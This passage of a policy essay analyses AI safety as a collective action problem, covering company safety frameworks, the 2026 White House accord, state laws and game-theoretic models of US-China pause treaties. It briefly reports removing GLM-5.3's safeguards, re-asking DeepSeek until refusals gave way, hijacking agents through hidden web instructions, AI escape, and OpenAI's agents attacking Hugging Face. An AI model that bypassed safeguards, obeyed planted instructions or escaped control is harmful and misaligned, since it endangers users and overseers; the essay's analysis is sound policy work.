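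The three companies with failing grades are xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that poor safety is a global problem. A leader that worried only about Chinese developers would overlook two of the three failing companies.

The reviewers graded each company in six categories.

| Category | Best grade | Companies with an F, out of nine |
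|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 |
| Current harms | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 |

Safety frameworks are a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Existential safety covers preparation for disasters such as losing control of AI. The pattern roughly fits the idea that methods spread further when they are easier to adopt. Publishing information or writing a framework takes some staff time, while thorough risk assessment can delay a release.

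Cost doesn't explain the whole pattern. Even the best company got only a D+ for existential safety, so the followers had no good example to copy. For loss of control, the quality of the best method and the lowest level of its use by any developer, the two parts of the earlier formula for shared safety, both seem low.

The grades are also a better measure of what companies disclose than of what they do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the reviewers relied largely on public documents, along with a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer. A secretive company could be more careful than its grade suggests, though rivals would find it hard to trust care they can't see.

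#### How much of a method a follower copies

Z.ai, a follower, adopted the easier part of a leader's method with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for about two weeks while it did more security checks and worked with vetted partners. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users at first. This closely resembled Anthropic's approach with Mythos.

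Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute them. Keeping them private would have protected people for longer, but it would have hurt Z.ai's business far more than a two-week delay, because open release attracts many of its users. Its shares had risen more than 2,000 percent between January and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for coming close to the leading American models. A company with that much to gain is unlikely to give up open release just because a competitor thinks it should.

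Z.ai has a stronger motive to adopt precautions that its own customers want. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was possibly better than other Chinese open models at resisting hijacking, in which hidden instructions, for example on a web page, take over an AI agent while it works for somebody. Hijacking directly harms a business that uses the agent, so resisting it could win Z.ai customers. The same business gains almost nothing when the model refuses to help someone make a weapon. Z.ai would bear the cost of those refusals, while most of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers.

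A careful leader can help by making a precaution cheaper or by showing that customers will pay for it. A precaution that remains expensive and mostly protects other people probably needs a rule that applies to every developer.

#### Safeguards that users can remove

Even a careful developer can't ensure its safeguards stay in place after it publishes a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, improve a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that an open-weight developer permanently loses all of these options once people have copies. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still does so after release, but people with the weights can often undo that training.

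Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals and found that the model could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in these results. But AISI, which has no such interest, reported that safeguards had barely hindered its own tests of earlier open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers simply asked again a few times.

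Safeguards on a downloaded model therefore constrain only the users who leave them in place. If a million people download a dangerous model and 99.9 percent of them keep its safeguards, a thousand people still have it without any. After release, safety depends on the least careful user, even if the developer was careful until then.

Open models help defenders too. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to another company, and researchers can study its inner workings. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Wide access may do more good than harm when defenders can handle the danger. Permanently losing control of a model matters most when one misuse could kill many people.

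### Which rule fits which danger

The evidence supports different rules for different dangers, depending on whether defenders can act before other developers catch up with the leader and whether people can repair the damage afterwards.

| Danger | Can defenders act in time? | Can people repair the damage? | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack through a software flaw | Often, if users install fixes quickly | Usually | Best shot for finding the flaw, weakest link for installing the fix |
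| Biological attack with help from AI | Only in part | No | Weakest link, among developers whose models could give real help |
| Escape of an AI system weaker than the defenders' | Perhaps | Perhaps | Between the two |
| Escape of an AI system stronger than the defenders' | Probably not | Perhaps not | Weakest link, or a shared hazard if several developers could cause it |

The third row depends on whether defenders can trust their own AI and how well the follower's system evades it. If the follower's system can hide or copy itself faster than the defenders can search, the follower's carelessness matters almost as much as it would with no defence.

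A danger can also shift from the rule in one row towards the rule in another. If software companies learn to deliver fixes within hours, cyberattacks will come closer to the best-shot rule, because a careful leader's discoveries will reach nearly everyone before attackers can use them. Cyberattacks will move away from that rule if the gap between closed and open models shrinks from six months to one, because the leader will have less time to find the flaws.

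## Company promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish rules for handling dangerous models, and all three now let those rules depend partly on how careful their rivals are. Their reasoning, which is close to the weakest-link view, is that one company's caution does little for the public if a rival with the same capability takes no precautions. They also have a commercial reason to think so, since precautions take time and money.

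### Permission to do less

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on April 15, covers models that could seriously help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, and defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported on April 16 that critics had singled out the clause allowing such changes.

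The clause could matter a great deal at the Critical level, where OpenAI's normal rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. If a rival had already released a comparable model without safeguards, OpenAI could in principle have relaxed its safeguard requirements for Astra.

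In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, Google calls frontier safety a global public good and warns that some of its precautions will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether to release a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. If similar models have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

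Google's wording is looser than OpenAI's. It does not require Google to announce that a rival's weak safeguards affected a decision. Google can also treat its protection of a model's weights as adequate if it matches the protection of similar models, whereas OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's. But for models that can greatly speed up AI research, Google's list of things to consider before deployment does not mention rivals' safeguards.

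### When a careless rival is a good excuse

The case for such clauses is strongest when a criminal can choose between models. If anyone can download an unguarded model that helps with cyberattacks, an equally capable model that refuses will stop only the attackers who don't know about the unguarded one or can't run it. Its refusals may also drive away honest security workers.

The excuse is much weaker when AI might escape its developer's control, because an escape at one company doesn't make an escape at another any less harmful or likely. Take the earlier example of three developers with a 1, 5 and 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Suppose the two safer ones relax their precautions until they are as dangerous as the third. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the shared risk stays at 30 percent. If each can independently cause a disaster, it rises from 34 to 66 percent. In that case,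 a company that used the weakest-link rule to justify relaxing would add serious risk.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition. A gradual decline in safety might also meet the condition at every step. If the developer with a 5 percent risk let that risk increase to 8 percent, the shared risk would rise by only about two percentage points, which a company under pressure could call insignificant.

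Clauses like these can also let one company's carelessness weaken safeguards at other companies. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 9, 7 and 2 on a ten-point scale, and the two careful ones promise only to stay above the careless one. Both could drop to 3 without breaking that promise.

### What Anthropic no longer promises alone

Anthropic used to promise caution regardless of what its rivals did, although it always kept the right to revise the promise. The May 14 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, and the July 8 version keeps the new approach.

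Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

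Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that developers be able to keep out even well-funded attackers. That would probably require about level four on the five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise governments on detecting such threats. It adds that companies under a credible common regime wouldn't need to treat one another as potential thieves. A common rule could therefore make some precautions cheaper as well as more widespread.

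In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research group, is concerned that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't keep.

Anthropic still makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. In the first two rows of the table, "advanced AI" means AI that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

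| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay its own AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have advanced AI | Make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with advanced AI has contained the risk | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection | Yes, until it does |
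| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Under the first promise, Anthropic would use its lead to work on safety, as supporters of a careful leader hope, but one close competitor is enough to release it from that promise. The second promise is the strategy of a player in an assurance game, who cooperates if everyone else does, so one careless competitor with advanced AI is enough to release Anthropic from it.

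So neither promise to delay covers a close race in which somebody is careless. That may be the most likely situation, since OpenAI took only weeks to build a model similar to Mythos, and no company scored above C+ in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

### Matching upwards

Rivals can also copy each other's caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top", and in September 2026 he tried to start one on a larger scale. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

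Two developments had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. He still thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now, he believes, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

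- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for anyone else.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
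- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

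This is what a race to the top should look like, but OpenAI may have had other reasons. The attack had damaged its reputation, and it had since signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes how he thinks good practices spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, and the method works only for practices that recruits or customers care about. He also admits that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence but speeds up everyone's progress.

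The November essay relies on legislation as well as example. Amodei proposes five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He reports that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

### Why inspectors are easier to match than speed

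Slowing down is like taking the precaution in the earlier weakest-link game with a prize, where each developer did best by skipping it, whatever its rival did.

Inspection is a much smaller burden. Suppose it is worth only 1 to each of two developers if both accept it. Accepting lowers a developer's payoff by 0.2, and a developer that refuses while its rival accepts gains a lead worth 0.1. If the rival accepts inspectors, a developer gets 0.8 by accepting them too and 0.1 by refusing. If the rival refuses, a developer that accepts loses 0.3, which is the 0.2 burden plus 0.1 from the rival's lead. This is an assurance game in which the possible loss from going first is small enough to risk.

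Letting in inspectors is also easier to reverse than slowing down. If no rival follows, a company can end the inspections, but it can't recover months lost to a slowdown. Rivals can also see whether evaluators are publishing reports, but they can only guess how much computing power a company puts into research.

Accepting inspectors doesn't slow any company down, but it may help with pacing, mainly by making a later promise about speed easier to check. Amodei calls it the key step for this. Evaluators could also supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's conditional promises require. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, though confidentiality will limit what it can tell each company about the other.

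### The White House accord

Two weeks before METR's access to Anthropic became public, the American government backed a set of voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

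- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it breaks into computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord leaves open whether its measures should eventually become law. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can legally enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

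xAI, one of the three companies with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, signed the accord. The other two, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign either, and Amazon makes the best American open-weight model.

Li Gan tested the accord in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using the model of three racing labs. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In the model, each lab still chooses how much computing power to spend on capability research, and a month's head start improves its chance at the prize as much as before, so it has just as much reason to hurry.

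Audits can still make the labs safer, but the labs offset part of the gain by moving faster. In one case, safety research produces knowledge 25 percent faster, which would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. But they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. On these numbers, the accord would be worth having, but it would not slow the race.

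An audit could slow the race if every company had to pass it before continuing with a more powerful model, because the audit would then delay them all. The accord calls on companies to fix the problems auditors find, but it sets no common rule requiring them to stop until they have.

### The obstacle in competition law

The companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. American competition law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could look like one even if its purpose was safety. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

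Even talking about a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

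Companies have more legal room when they act separately. Anthropic can invite evaluators without consulting anybody, and OpenAI can independently do the same. This is another reason inspection is easier to match than speed. A public promise to slow down if rivals do is riskier, because a court might see it as an invitation to agree. If a statute requires a company to slow down, the company doesn't need an agreement with its rivals.

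### Legal minimum standards

Three American states have passed laws that set minimum duties for large frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

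Such laws target the companies that matter most under the weakest-link rule, because a careless company has to improve to comply, while a careful one may already do what they require. A company can also treat the law as a minimum. For example, OpenAI (2026) says it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the baseline requirements of California's law and a European code of practice, and that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further.

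The legal minimum is still low. The framework a company publishes need not be strict, and companies report incidents only after something has gone wrong. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. A fine that small would hardly deter a company that expected to gain an important lead by breaking the rules, although the bad publicity might hurt the company more.

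New York's law also doesn't cover developers with little revenue, however capable their models are. States would struggle to enforce any of these laws against a foreign company that does no business there and publishes its weights online. The laws also don't stop people from removing the safeguards from a model they have already downloaded. Even the duties on American companies may not last, because the federal government opposes differing state rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to protect companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

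A single standard might cover more developers than individual company promises do. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers submit frontier models to a common standards body up to 30 days before release. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that the reviews would apply to open and closed models from any country. They would be voluntary at first and might become mandatory. If every company had to wait the same time, none would fall behind its rivals by submitting to a review. But a wait before release wouldn't stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one.

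### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

The companies that call for a coordinated slowdown are mostly those already ahead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. His promise that companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage" may not reassure a smaller competitor, since it suggests the leaders would stay ahead.

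Whether they would depends on how the limit works. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage in capability, while one that slows only the leader lets the follower catch up. The second rule is fairer to newcomers, but it does less for safety if the follower is careless or adds a hazard of its own.

Supporters of regulation reply that small companies don't have to bear the burden. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary compliance work, and Hassabis would exempt startups' non-frontier models. These exemptions would help most startups, but not those trying to reach the frontier.

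Even if the suspicion about motives is justified, a slowdown may still be a good idea. In Gan's main case, labs race harder when there are more of them, so a rule that kept newcomers out could both reduce the danger and increase the leaders' profits. A government that wanted only to reduce the danger could make the leaders share those profits, much as a windfall clause would.

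## What the structure implies for agreements between the United States and China

A rule that slowed every American company would not cover Chinese companies. In Gan's model, a foreign rival would overtake a strictly paced American industry after about 14 months. An agreement between the two governments could prevent that, but the terms it would need depend on the composition rule.

### What each rule asks of a treaty

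| Rule | What the treaty has to do | Who has to join |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Set a common minimum and help states that can't meet it | Every state able to build the dangerous system |
| Best shot | Share the cost of safety research and publish the results | The states best at the research |
| First finisher | Make winning less valuable | Every state with a real chance of winning |
| Shared hazard | Lower each state's own risk | As many capable states as possible |
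| Mutual restraint | Check that nobody breaks the limit, and respond in time if somebody does | Every state able to break it |

A best-shot treaty is the easiest to start, because the United States could pay for safety research and publish it without China's consent, and China could use the results. A treaty would still help, since each country would prefer that the other pay for the research. A weakest-link treaty achieves little until every capable state joins, and the last to join may need technical help more than persuasion.

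Under the first-finisher rule, the loser needs a reason not to gamble. A treaty could promise it a share of the profits or guarantee its security, though a powerful enough winner could break either promise.

Mutual restraint is the hardest kind of agreement to arrange, because each side has to know that the other is also holding back. An American assessment of START, the treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear arms, divided verification into three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and responding before it is too late. With AI, responding in time may be the hardest of the three.

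### Whether the two countries have a trust problem

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States and China are in an assurance game. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument but conclude that the United States should not race. Under these assumptions, they argue, a race would make a first strike and loss of control of the AI more likely, and would give the few people in charge of the AI power over their own government.

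In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back if q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. This conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 3, each country would have to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back.

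They also describe how a frightened government might race anyway. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they would build it. But if inspections could lower the chance of China building one to 5 percent, they would do better to hold back.

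Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are less hopeful in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, each country chooses between normal development and a faster kind that neglects safety, and exactly one of them builds AGI whatever they choose. Here is an example with invented numbers. Finishing first is worth 10 more than finishing second, and accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first by 30 percentage points, whatever its rival does. Accelerating is therefore worth 3. If each country thinks the expected harm from the extra danger is less than 3, both accelerate, which leaves their chances even, as before, but increases the danger. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived danger exceeds the advantage of being first, though the two countries may still race.

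Much of the disagreement comes from what "holding back" means. In the RAND model, somebody builds AGI anyway, so a careful country mainly improves its rival's chances. Katzke and Futerman assume that if both countries hold back, nobody builds a superintelligence.

Beliefs about the danger matter too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, works out where the dividing line falls if restraint by both sides really does prevent the technology. Let W be the value of winning and D the loss from a disaster. Racing alone is attractive only if

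chance of disaster < W / (W + D)

Below that line the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in an assurance game. The line is at 10 percent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 percent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good.

According to the post, the fear of losing to the rival doesn't move this line. It does affect how much trust the countries need. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and a disaster would be 20 times as bad as winning the race would be good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, the post's payoffs imply that a country should hold back when it is more than 45 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it has to be more than 62 percent sure. So evidence that its rival will hold back can persuade a government to do the same only if that government already takes the danger seriously.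 Otherwise, it first needs evidence that AI is dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of a disaster is growing, and cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They also report the usual response, given here by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

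#### What inspectors would reveal

Two countries that both want a treaty may still refuse the inspections it needs, because inspections thorough enough to prove that a country is complying may also reveal its weaknesses to its rival. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. The problem is worst when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses look alike.

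Katzke and Futerman concede that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely, but they think a superintelligence project would be different because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. This is only partly reassuring, because companies use the same chips to serve customers, train new models and do safety research. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but someone has to go inside or monitor the chips to learn what it is doing.

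### How long a pause can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how good the monitoring would have to be. The follower starts six months behind the leader, and both go through the same takeoff period as the three labs in Gan's other paper.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it slows down and needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project. They imply that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

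A leader that pauses alone can therefore stay ahead for 12 months. If both countries race, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader uses the 12 months for safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent. A 12-month joint pause lowers it only slightly more, to 27 percent, but a joint pause can continue beyond 12 months. The risk falls to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36.

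These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's project. If the second country also finishes, a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79 percent. A treaty that works very well under the first-finisher rule can therefore be nearly useless under a shared hazard, unless it also makes the follower's system safer.

#### Why the time to respond shrinks

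During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. A country that breaks the agreement late in the pause has far more computing power than one that breaks it at the start, so it catches up sooner and its rival has less time to notice and respond.

Gan assigns invented values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race openly. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and 1 if the rival does respond, because both are then racing openly. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent, where its average payoff is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about the 2.5 that a country gets when both comply.

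The shorter the time to respond, the more monitoring it takes to keep that chance at 32 percent. Neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, since it gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Still worth it for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
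| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. The gap between the two countries' AI is then the same as at the start, so someone looking only at the gap would see no reason for the agreement to fail.

Cooperation can end much earlier or later under different assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the 36-month pause ends as scheduled. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, cooperation ends after 10.9 months.

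The countries can also agree that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader, and let inspectors verify this. Cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries will pay for more monitoring and be less tempted to cheat. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

#### Where the result is fragile

A 32 percent chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. That is acceptable only if both governments calculate as they do in the model.

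The agreement is also harder to keep when the follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it. Such a follower, starting six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At Gan's usual monitoring cost, two such countries would never reach an agreement, though at half that cost they could. But if Chinese developers copy a great deal from American models, as Mowshowitz believes Moonshot did, a halted leader has longer to respond than the size of its lead suggests.

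A very high risk can undermine an agreement to pause by making it unbelievable that either country would resume racing if the other cheated. When Gan uses the risks from the model itself, 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a full pause, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. Its rival knows this, so nothing deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be believable, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to 10.4.

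Gan also treats a country as the loser once its rival passes it, even if the country could still finish first. In the main example the country usually would finish first, because a follower that cheated from the first day and got no response for three years would still finish after the leader. The time limit therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the rival could use it to attack.

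### Plan A

The AI Futures Project describes one such agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its computing power and opens its research to the other. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

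The plan fits mutual restraint well because most of its terms concern verification. But its pause lasts 60 months, and in Gan's main example cooperation fails in less than 20. Cheaper monitoring would help, but by month 32 the follower could catch up in about four months, and the catch-up time would keep falling.

The comparison is rough, because Plan A pauses at a much higher level of capability than Gan's example does, but it also suggests a remedy. The time to respond shrinks as computing power grows, so a treaty that limited new chips as well as counting them would make it shrink more slowly. Such a treaty would also be more demanding for both countries, which want the chips for ordinary business.

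### When one country's rules raise everyone's risk

Without an agreement, a government may still regulate its own companies. Gan finds that some rules that make the leader's AI safer also make the world more dangerous if the follower keeps racing.

| The leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk of catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
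| A ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Researchers may use only older AI models | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| A 12-month pause for safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

With no follower, the ceiling would lower the risk from 75 to 65 percent. The ceiling hardly slows development early on, when AI is still fairly weak and the monthly risk is low, but slows it a great deal near the end. The follower then catches up just when the systems are most dangerous, and both countries spend a long time in a stage that one country would otherwise have rushed through alone.

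A pause at the start delays research when delay does the least harm, whereas fixed limits spread the delay over the whole period. A government that can't get an agreement should therefore slow down early, although this is politically awkward because the danger is least obvious then.

The follower in these calculations also learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If both countries' projects run to completion, even a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94 percent risk. The risk falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's new safety knowledge. Publishing safety methods may therefore protect the leader's own population more than another month of delay would, provided the follower uses them.

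Better protection of capability research helps in a different way, by giving the leader more time. Halving the rate at which the follower picks up discoveries lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as limits on chips might, lengthens the catch-up time to only about 13 months.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could instead share some of its capability research in return for a promise. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, base their model on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with nuclear power, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have, and Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine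 to forgo them.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race is unlikely to work, though it would be simpler than sharing knowledge. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays every year, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the follower is no longer a threat. The follower can foresee this and will refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

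Whether the leader and the follower can reach a deal depends partly on the size of the gap between them. If AI brings few benefits before the final breakthrough, a follower that is far behind will accept a deal because it has little chance of winning. If the benefits along the way and the final prize are both large, the leader will bargain only with a follower close enough to worry it. In some cases, a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager also find that such deals can work even when neither country can fully check what the other is doing.

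The follower benefits from receiving methods the leader has already tested, since it doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes. But this conflicts with Gan's result. Sharing capability research keeps the follower close, which makes the leader's promise believable but also leaves the leader less time to respond if the follower cheats. Stafford and Trager suggest defining the bargain as sharing only research up to a certain date, which would limit this problem.

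The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. Critics of the treaty say that help with civilian nuclear power spread weapons technology, and civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI. Unlike a power station, which is not itself a weapon, a model that designs medicines or writes software may already have most of the abilities that a government doesn't want its rival to develop.

### Deterrence by sabotage

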